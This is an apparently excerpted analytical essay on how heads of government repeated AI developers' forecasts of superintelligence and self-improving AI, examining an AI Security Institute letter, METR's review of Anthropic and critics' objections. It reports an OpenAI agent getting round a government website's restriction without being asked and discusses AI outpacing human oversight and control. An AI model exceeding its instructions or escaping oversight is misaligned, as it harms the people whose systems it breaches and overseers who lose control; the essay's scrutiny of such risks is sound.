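He was less restrained in his first speech after joining the Cabinet. According to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, he said that the choices people made now mattered "as we cross the threshold into the age of superintelligence". Von der Leyen had spoken of AI approaching human reasoning within a year. He went further by describing AI beyond human ability as something already beginning. But "age" and "threshold" are vague, and he may only have meant that the most capable systems were improving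 quickly.

The minister described an OpenAI agent that, while searching for information about public spending on medicines, bypassed a restriction on an Australian government website without being asked to. The Australian government said that no personal medical records were known to have been accessed. From this and similar risks, he concluded that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* adds that he confirmed the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini, and planned to look at strengthening a cyber security bill.

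The Australian case is good evidence that an agent can exceed its instructions while doing a harmless task, but poor evidence of superintelligence, since a moderately skilled person can get round a restriction on a website. Narayan's policies follow from the incident and would be sensible even if AI never improved again. Mentioning superintelligence gave him a headline but did not strengthen his case. Burnham later told a committee of lawmakers that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported.

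### The critics

Most of the writers and scholars who objected to such predictions were responding to newspapers and AI companies rather than ministers, but their arguments also apply to ministers who repeat the predictions.

The science writer Philip Ball objected to the industry's forecasts because of its poor forecasting record. In 2019, for example, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Scientists have made similar mistakes. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ and train them.

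But forecasts have also underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned experienced forecasters to predict AI's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. They expected about 13%, but the best system scored about 50%. In these few examples, people seem to have expected too much when they predicted that AI would replace a worker, and too little when they predicted a test score. A radiologist reads scans, but also talks to patients and other doctors and takes responsibility for the result. Ball's objection is therefore stronger against forecasts about whole jobs, or about society, than against forecasts about performance on tests.

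Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that building a large AI model does not make someone an authority on human thought, employment or the fate of the species, yet reporters routinely ask model builders about all three. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna had made a related argument in 2023, in the Scientific American essay on the harm that existing systems do. They were replying to that spring's statement on extinction, which Sunak later quoted.

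Bender's point fits the British record fairly well. Sunak met three company chiefs before he spoke about extinction, and two ministers asked a chipmaker to assess Britain's prospects. Her point fits less well when the question is technical. The people who build and test models are the right people for a minister to ask whether a model can write a working cyberattack, along with somebody independent who can check their answer. Bender's objection also applies to her, because a linguist has no special authority on how fast the technology will improve.

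Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected more generally that nobody has the special knowledge such forecasts require. They made this case most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which was addressed to governments in general. An insurer, they point out, can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that putting a number on it does not make it more reliable.

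Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that have since been answered. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events, and that nobody can measure whether it does. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 10% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none happens. By the first forecaster's estimates, the chance of no disasters was about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20), and by the second's it was about 82%. So even 20 false alarms would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about seven. Human extinction is a single case, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

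I think this is the best of the objections. It makes Hubinger's 10% hard to defend as a measurement, though the figure might be defensible as a report of what an informed person believes. The objection also applies to low numbers such as 0.38%, so a minister cannot conclude from the lack of a reliable figure that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this. They still want governments to address the risk, but to prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Narayan's proposals would pass that test. A ban on superintelligence probably would not, because it would impose large costs if the danger turned out to be remote.

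Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, who study the law and ethics of technology at Oxford, discussed what the public should demand. In 2024, they and their colleague Chris Russell had already proposed one such demand, that developers should have a legal duty to make chatbots give truthful answers. They worried about answers that sound confident but are subtly wrong, which individual readers may not notice but which gradually degrade what people know. Such a demand has a practical advantage over an argument about 2036 because a court could decide whether a company had met it.

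In YouGov polling reported by City AM, 96% of people wanted audits of powerful AI systems and 90% wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. Agreement above 90% usually means that the question mentioned no drawbacks, so support would presumably drop if audits made products more expensive or delayed them. The trust figure is more informative, because ministers who quote executives to reassure the public, as Kyle and Kendall did, are quoting people whom very few of their listeners trust.

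### The scientists who take the forecasts seriously

On 28 September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and other scientists published a paper on the other side of the debate. Some of them work for developers, so the argument from interest applies to them. It does not apply in the same way to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, or to Bengio, a university professor.

The two men had already made much of their case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they wrote with 23 others and published in *Science* in May 2024. They relied on trends in AI's inputs rather than intuition about a date. Chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective every year and training methods 2.5 times as efficient, so a fixed budget would go 3.5 times as far each year (1.4 × 2.5), or about 500 times as far after five years. The largest companies also had enough cash to multiply the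 size of their training runs by 100 to 1,000. AI had already overtaken people in some narrow areas, such as predicting how proteins fold, so they argued that there was no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level.

They wrote that existing systems lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long it would take to develop them. They asked governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical areas "within this decade or the next", meaning by the end of the 2030s.

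This answers part of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. Growth in computing power is a measurement, with past cases to count, and one can argue from it without claiming to foresee the future. The step from more computing power to human-level ability is still a judgement, but the two sides are closer on it than their tone suggests, since the Science paper gave no probability. Ball's objection is harder for Hinton to answer, because Hinton made the prediction about radiologists himself. He has since said that he was too general and should have been talking only about reading scans. That correction is fair, and a politician repeating his newer warnings would do well to ask which parts of them might need similar narrowing.

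## Burnham's warning of November 2026 and the letter behind it

Burnham gave his warning on 30 November 2026 to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Without naming a year, he said that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" and that AI was at a tipping point where it could start to do significant harm.

The phrase "a lot closer" leaves out how far away Burnham thought self-improving AI still was. He could have meant that it had been twenty years away and was now ten, or that it had been three years away and was now one. So nobody will be able to show that he got the date wrong, whereas they can with von der Leyen's "next year". But a minister drafting a safety law would need to know which he meant.

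According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wants governments to agree on four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt these guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

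Burnham set the guardrails as goals and attached no penalty for developers that miss them. The first may be impossible to meet at present. *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, HeadTopics' German summary of the advice he had received, reports that there is no known way to fully ensure that AI models always act as their developers intend. Governments could sign the compact in 2027 and still be unable to keep to it, unless they were willing to hold back models that failed the test. Burnham asked the companies for transparency and cooperation with the AI Security Institute (AISI).

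Much of the rest of his announcement was about cyberattacks. One had knocked out services at the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and he said its "speed and nature" suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. Both measures respond to people misusing existing AI, and they would be sensible even if no AI system ever built its successor.

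### Two phone calls and a letter

Burnham called Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November. Downing Street wrote that he pressed both men on what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were, and that he would speak to Altman in the coming days. The next day AISI's directors sent him the letter that became his main source. The institute published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

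Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on the afternoon he spoke, so MPs could compare his words with his source almost immediately. By contrast, the Commission had named von der Leyen's sources only after a formal request. Neither side has published what Amodei and Hassabis told Burnham, so it is hard to say how much of his alarm came from them, though he could have got most of it from the letter.

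AISI is a better source than a company chief because it doesn't sell AI, but it has interests of its own. It is part of a government department, and a body that tests dangerous technology tends to get more money when ministers are worried. It also needs the developers' goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a September report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about this in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", a much milder phrase than those he used in November.

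### What AISI measured

AISI's own measurements mostly concern cyberattacks. In December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, and that the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3.

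The institute published a more striking result late on 1 December, the day after Burnham spoke. It had spent five months building a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it, the second in just over five hours without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it".

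The five months were spent building the test and the five hours passing it, so the contrast is less dramatic than it sounds. The simulated company also had no one defending its network, and the institute had removed the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. There are no earlier scores on the test, so it can't show a trend, and the designers may have misjudged how hard it was. The institute did see both models carry out original security research by themselves, which it had not seen a model do before. That has some bearing on self-improvement, because a self-improving system would need to do research. But security research is a favourable case, since an attacker finds out quickly whether an idea worked.

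### What the developers told it

The figures on AI building AI came largely from the companies and were summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the company's research involved substantial help from AI. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

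The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company.

These figures measure activity, so an agent that runs the same failed experiment twenty times adds twenty experiments to the total without improving the next model. The comparison with pay has a similar weakness, because OpenAI presumably doesn't pay its own retail price. The Anthropic figure is a little better because it required a judgment about who did most of each task, but Anthropic made that judgment itself. AISI acknowledged that much of the data rested on the developers' internal assessments.

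### What it judged

The letter's conclusion goes beyond both sets of figures. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, as writing that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could exceed people's capacity to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

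They reached this view partly by considering incomplete automation. Suppose AI agents write more code and run more experiments than people have time to check. The company will then use other AI systems to do the checking, and any mistakes those systems miss can end up in the next generation of models. This could happen while the company still employs plenty of people, so the directors' worry doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. This seems to me the strongest part of their case, and Burnham hardly used it.

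Secrecy adds to the problem because developers increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A government that tests only released models is therefore testing outdated ones.

The AI Security Institute also described what might slow progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and that there are reasons progress "could slow down as well as speed up". Inc. Russia reports that the institute's warning gave 2027 as the earliest year when AI-assisted research might considerably speed up progress. That date does not indicate when, or whether, AI will do the research alone.

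### How the wording changed

Burnham kept the directors' main hedge when he read their conclusion to the committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes him saying "highly uncertain" and reports that he also said it was not "all doom". Some of the news coverage was less careful. WSOC-TV, carrying an Associated Press story, changed the phrase to "though is not certain", which suggests much less doubt. A Daily Mail article, as summarised in HeadTopics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, left out the doubt and described the loss of control as having already happened.

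| Who | What they said about control | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's directors | AI could outrun oversight and control | "Highly uncertain" |
| Burnham, to MPs | The same | "Highly uncertain" |
| WSOC-TV | The same | "Not certain" |
| 10 Downing Street | AI is advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control | No doubt expressed about the advance |
| HeadTopics, on the Daily Mail | AI has already advanced beyond meaningful human control | No doubt expressed |

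News reports disagree about who first said "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes the words to the letter, while WSOC-TV and CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* attribute them to Burnham. He was probably summarising the letter, because in CNA's version the phrase directly follows the directors' point about accelerating development. Whoever said it first, the claim has to be a judgement, because the directors themselves warned that clear evidence of a company approaching recursive self-improvement might only appear once the process was under way.

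Downing Street also changed the meaning of the term. AISI's primer defines recursive self-improvement as AI research that needs no human intervention, but Downing Street quoted Burnham describing it as AI that builds itself "without human control". An AI system might do all the research on its successor while its owners kept the power to halt it, just as a factory can run all night with nobody inside and still stop when the manager presses a button. The directors think full automation would make control harder to keep. That is a plausible empirical claim, but Downing Street's wording makes it true by definition.

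The timing and meaning of the "tipping point" also changed. In the written statement, the world was "approaching" it, and it meant the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. In front of the committee, Burnham said "we're at the tipping point", this time meaning the moment when AI could become seriously harmful. Politicians often speak loosely under questioning, but the difference matters here because the phrase appeared in so many of the headlines.

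### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November, METR had published the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

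The team used Anthropic's own index of test scores to compare how fast the company's models had improved before and after October 2025. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

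The result depends on debatable choices, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, which would make the recent climb look too steep. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

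METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the old rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without AI. AI is therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the new rate, and about 2.1 with its high figure of 3.

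In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but both figures could be roughly right. Suppose half the time on a research project is spent writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, which is a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

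The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in charge and that most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. METR did see "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Its findings give much stronger support to Burnham's claim that AI is speeding up its own development than to the claim that AI is close to managing without people.

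Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and the second is a real safety concern. But a company about to sell shares to the public stands to gain from a report that its products are improving twice as fast, and readers can't see what the company removed.

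METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey. The team was also open about its own doubts, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements among METR's researchers.

Their access also revealed figures that the public could not see. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section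 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A prime minister relying on the public report would have been too sure that the speedup was below two, even though nothing the company wrote was plainly untrue.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

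The serious disagreement about AI helping to build AI is over whether that help will compound. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in September that people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. In the same story, which CityNews carried as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, he said that experiments in which AI trained new AI systems by itself had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

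Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that month that the feedback loop is too weak. To see what "too weak" could mean, suppose that each generation of AI makes research *g* times as fast, but that the next generation needs *r* times as much research as the last one did, because the easy ideas have gone. If the first generation takes *T* months, the one that comes *n* generations later takes

T × (r / g)ⁿ months

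Progress accelerates if each generation of AI increases the speed of research by a larger factor than it increases the amount of research needed for the next. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each generation makes research 1.4 times faster. If each new generation needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, the later ones take about 5.1 months, then 4.4, and so on, and all the generations together take less than 42 months (6 / (1 − 1.2/1.4)), however many there are. In reality, a shortage of chips or electricity would interrupt this runaway progress. If each generation instead needs 1.6 times as much research, the later ones take 6.9 months, then 7.8, so progress slows down even though AI helps just as much.

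METR's result is evidence against the second case for the past year at Anthropic, because progress there got faster. But one year's data do not show how much harder the next ideas will be to find, so the result can't settle what happens next. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about obstacles several times and had no confidence in this conclusion. Naam wrote before METR published these figures.

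Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, rejects the idea more completely. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* he called it "nonsense" that an AI system would start producing better and better AIs by itself. He argued that it would have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. The same article describes an experiment that gives his view some support. An AI system spent four rounds adjusting a language model's training and improved the model's scores only modestly.

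His point about hardware is right over the long run, since chip factories take years to build. It is less convincing over one or two years, because better training methods can get more out of chips a company already owns. Paul Christiano, who until this year was head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, expects this to happen. He told audiences in November that within a year or two AI would probably begin to automate AI research and bring much faster gains (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Christiano isn't a complete outsider, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he thinks the industry should probably slow down now.

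### "Much faster than anyone expected"

Downing Street wrote that the most advanced models were improving "much faster than anyone expected". Taken literally, this is false, because Amodei's 2024 essay had given 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI, and von der Leyen had named the same year in her speech. Burnham had spoken to one of them two days before Downing Street made the claim.

A harder test of the claim is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Its writers later compared the scenario with events and judged that real progress was slower. After METR's report, the blogger thezvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments can be right, because they were made at different times and the second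 concerns only one company's research speed. Neither gives much support to the claim that AI has moved "much faster" than "anyone" expected, since the first put progress behind the scenario and the second put it only months ahead.

Other published warnings were similar to Burnham's. Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues had argued in their September paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement), as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

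But many well-informed people were surprised. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. AISI admitted that the pace of its cyber results had surprised it. AI researchers in the large surveys also forecast human-level AI in the 2040s. The phrase "faster than most experts expected" would have been accurate and nearly as alarming.

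People were surprised partly because, until November, few outside Anthropic had seen the scores of its unreleased models. The trend is steeper when those models are included. Anyone looking only at models on public sale could argue, as thezvi concedes, that the rate of improvement had barely changed apart from one jump.

### The first reactions

No group of scientists appears to have asked Burnham to withdraw or correct his statement in the four days after he made it, but that is only weak evidence that they agreed with him. The letter to von der Leyen came almost six months after her speech, once the Commission had disclosed her sources. Burnham also left scientists less to object to, since he gave no date, published his main source the same day and repeated the doubts in it. Bentley had called self-building AI nonsense, and presumably still thinks so, but he said it before Burnham spoke.

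On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the developer for pursuing recursive self-improvement, which Burnham later warned about. People who sign such a statement must think this is possible, or there would be little point in condemning the race. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen had made nearly the opposite complaint, that companies were exaggerating what AI would soon do.

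Burnham's critics in the press mostly wanted him to go further. The Daily Mail article faulted him for a lack of urgency, noting that he had needed persuading to give AI a Cabinet minister. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic over safety, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that AI was becoming superhumanly good at hacking and predicted a very large number of incidents in 2027, according to Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*. His forecast gives a year, unlike Burnham's, but he did not say how many incidents would count as a very large number.

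On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make the model safer. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, doubted that voluntary steps would be enough. He told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring and transparency within weeks, but these will also be voluntary. Under Harvey's proposal, a government could ask for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Governments can now see that evidence only if Anthropic agrees.

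## Leaders and officials in other countries

Outside the EU institutions and Britain, it is hard to find a leader or senior official who, like von der Leyen, publicly gave a near date for human-level AI that came from a developer or investor. Ben Buchanan, a former American official, gave a date but did not cite companies for it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, heard a date from OpenAI's president, but he did not repeat it in his reported remarks. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, took up an investor's claim about superintelligence, but the claim did not include a date.

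This record is sparse and comes mostly from English-language news reports, so speeches that leaders gave in German, French or Hindi may well contain better examples.

### Two of Joe Biden's advisers

In March 2025, Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in Biden's White House, talked to the columnist Ezra Klein for a New York Times podcast episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He expected AGI "in the next couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", which ends in January 2029. The episode's description defines AGI as a system that can beat people at almost any cognitive task.

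He based the forecast on trends he had seen while in government. According to New York Times Opinion, Klein invited him partly because he had no connection to an AI laboratory. That makes him a more independent source than any of the three executives the Commission named, although the trends were presumably in the developers' own products.

Buchanan's forecast was still far from ordinary expert opinion. He called human-level AI by 2029 "quite likely", which normally means a chance of more than half. A straight line between the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance in the 2023 survey of AI researchers puts the chance by 2029 at about 14%. Part of the gap comes from the survey's stricter definition of human-level AI. Buchanan's forecast has two more years to come true.

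The episode's title replaced the former adviser's "quite likely" with "knows" and attributed his view to "the government". Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) quotes Klein as saying that "person after person", from AI laboratories and from government, had contacted him to say that human-level AI was about to arrive. But officials who follow AI often talk to the laboratories, so he may have heard some of the same evidence twice.

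The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that Klein had declared AGI imminent "with too much certainty", though he agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came. He objected more to Klein's confidence than to the official's, and fairly, because the hedge had been dropped.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, cited the interview in a broader complaint about policy. It argued that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects of current AI, and that the American government under both Biden and Trump had acted as "chief enabler" of the companies in that race. The description fits Biden's record only partly, because some of his policy seems to have gone against the industry's wishes. His administration restricted exports of the most advanced chips to stop China from overtaking the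 United States, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that his senior officials privately judged every move by that aim. The restrictions protected American developers from Chinese competitors, but Nvidia lost customers because of them.

Buchanan told Klein that Biden's team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a similar warning with three days left in the job. In Axios's summary, he said the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe. That gives governments a deadline without forecasting what AI will be able to do by then. At a White House briefing earlier that week, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), he had called the "breathtaking speed" of AI's effects the greatest geopolitical threat to the country, without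 giving a date.

Sullivan came closer to a forecast when a podcast interviewer asked how soon he expected powerful AI. He said people had to take very seriously the possibility that it would arrive within a couple of years. This wording is much better than "we expect", because it gives a reason to prepare and remains true even if powerful AI doesn't arrive in that time.

An investor influenced Sullivan on another subject. Sullivan told Axios that Marc Andreessen had urged him to consider the advantages, as well as the risks, of having other countries run their AI on American systems. Sullivan thought this "a very fair point". Andreessen invests in technology start-ups, so he may well profit if American systems spread.

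### Netanyahu and the year 2029

Netanyahu's dealings with developers are unusually well documented. In June 2023 he spoke to Elon Musk by phone, and the next day he announced that he would set up a team on national AI policy. i24NEWS's *Israel’s PM Netanyahu hails dawn of AI-era after call with Elon Musk* reports that Musk said Israel could be a "significant factor" in AI. Huang later gave Britain similar praise.

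Netanyahu also spoke to Altman that month. He then told the podcaster Lex Fridman, more openly than most leaders do, that he had drawn several conclusions from his conversations with two men. One was that there was "no opportunity of not entering AI with full force". All Israel News identifies the men as Musk and Altman, whose companies sell AI.

In September 2023 Netanyahu met Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the physicist Max Tegmark for a public discussion in California. Brockman praised the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google, for predicting AGI in 2029 and the merging of people with machines in 2030. Musk said the prediction seemed "almost exactly right", though he doubted that the brain implants made by his company Neuralink would be ready by 2030. All Israel News' headline, *'2030 is when the merge happens,' OpenAI president tells Netanyahu* (2023), attributes the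 2030 forecast to Brockman, but he was repeating Kurzweil's.

According to Brockman, Kurzweil got his date by extrapolating from the past growth of computing power. His forecast, like Hinton and Bengio's later argument, therefore depends on a judgement about how much more capable the extra computing power will make AI.

Netanyahu echoed the developers' urgency without naming a year. *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could 'cannibalize' more jobs than it creates* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he compared AI to "having nuclear technology in the Stone Age", worried about monopolies and lost jobs, and said he did not know how things would turn out. Days later he told the United Nations, "We may have but a few years to adapt to the AI revolution", as Fox News reported. "A few years" could fit a forecast of 2029, then six years away. But he may have had no particular forecast in mind, since he was also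 drawing a contrast with the centuries people took to adapt to farming and the decades they took to adapt to industry.

Back in Israel, Netanyahu told his cabinet that he had been working on a national plan for several months and wanted the country to rank third in the world in AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu*. He had therefore started the plan before Brockman mentioned 2029. The Jerusalem Post reported that by August 2026 he had launched a National AI Program and compared AI's effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. By then, about half the time between Brockman's remark and 2029 had passed. The war that began in October 2023 is an obvious reason for delay, but the pace also suggests that he never treated Kurzweil's date as a deadline.

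### Lee Jae-myung and Masayoshi Son

President Lee met Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, in Seoul on 5 December 2025. SoftBank is a major backer of OpenAI (Lee and Hotham, 2025, *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, AFP). Son told him that superintelligence would be 10,000 times greater than the human brain and that people would be like goldfish beside it.

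In the English version of Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025), Lee replied that such a system seemed likely to win Nobel Prizes in scientific fields, and asked whether people should welcome a world in which it also won the literature prize. Son thought it could win that prize. Neither man is reported to have named a year.

Lee predicted what superintelligence could do if it existed, so his remark commits him to very little. Under a weak reading, the prediction had nearly come true already, since Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The strong reading requires a machine to choose the problem and make the discovery by itself.

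Son's figure is harder to interpret because intelligence has no unit in which one mind could be 10,000 times another. Suppose he had meant 10,000 times the effective compute of today's models. At the 15-fold annual growth that Negele and colleagues estimated, developers would reach that level in about three and a half years (15^3.4 ≈ 10,000), but nobody can say how much more intelligent the models would then be. An opinion piece on the South African technology site ITWeb warns that the term "superintelligence" can merge abilities as different as recall and judgement into a single property that can simply be increased. Its writer also objects to the "privileged access to political leaders" that technology billionaires enjoy.

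The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5* reports that Lee asked Son for suggestions on making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Lee already had that goal, along with a national project to build and connect AI infrastructure, which Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Chief Son Meets with S. Korean Pres. Lee* calls an "AI expressway". They also discussed infrastructure investment, so Son was advising a government on plans in which his company might take part.

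An editorial in the South Korean newspaper Financial News, *Advice from Masayoshi Son, Who Identified 'Energy' as Korea's Weakness* (2025), urged the country to listen to Son about energy. His advice is easier to check than his claim about the brain, because engineers can compare a country's power supply with what its planned data centres will use.

In July 2026 Lee presented an AI declaration to the heads of technology companies in San Francisco. According to his office's website, he promised to make South Korea a global hub for AI production and to adopt AI faster and more effectively than any other country. Like Kendall's plan for Britain, his plan would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived.

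### Hassabis in Athens

In September 2025 the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, shared a stage in Athens with Hassabis, and it was Hassabis who urged patience. In the official transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Demis Hassabis* (Prime Minister of Greece, 2025), Hassabis says that AI was "overhyped in the near term" and gives much the same forecast for AGI as he gave at Davos four months later.

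Mitsotakis gave no date for AGI. He was worried about jobs, and said that AI was already displacing workers in the United States, that changes in the labour market "may actually happen sooner than we think", and that the concentration of great wealth in very few companies could cause serious unrest. None of this contradicts Hassabis, because employers can replace some workers with systems that fall well short of AGI.

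Mitsotakis strengthened one of Hassabis's claims, perhaps without noticing. In Athens, Hassabis said that AGI specifically would have maybe ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at maybe ten times the speed. The moderator quoted this as a claim about AI in general, and Mitsotakis then said that "this transformation" would be much more significant than the Industrial Revolution. His statement left out both the condition that somebody must first build AGI and Hassabis's "maybes".

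Netanyahu, Kendall and Trump have made the same comparison. It appeals to politicians because it sounds as momentous as a forecast with a date, but it can't be proved wrong when a particular year passes.

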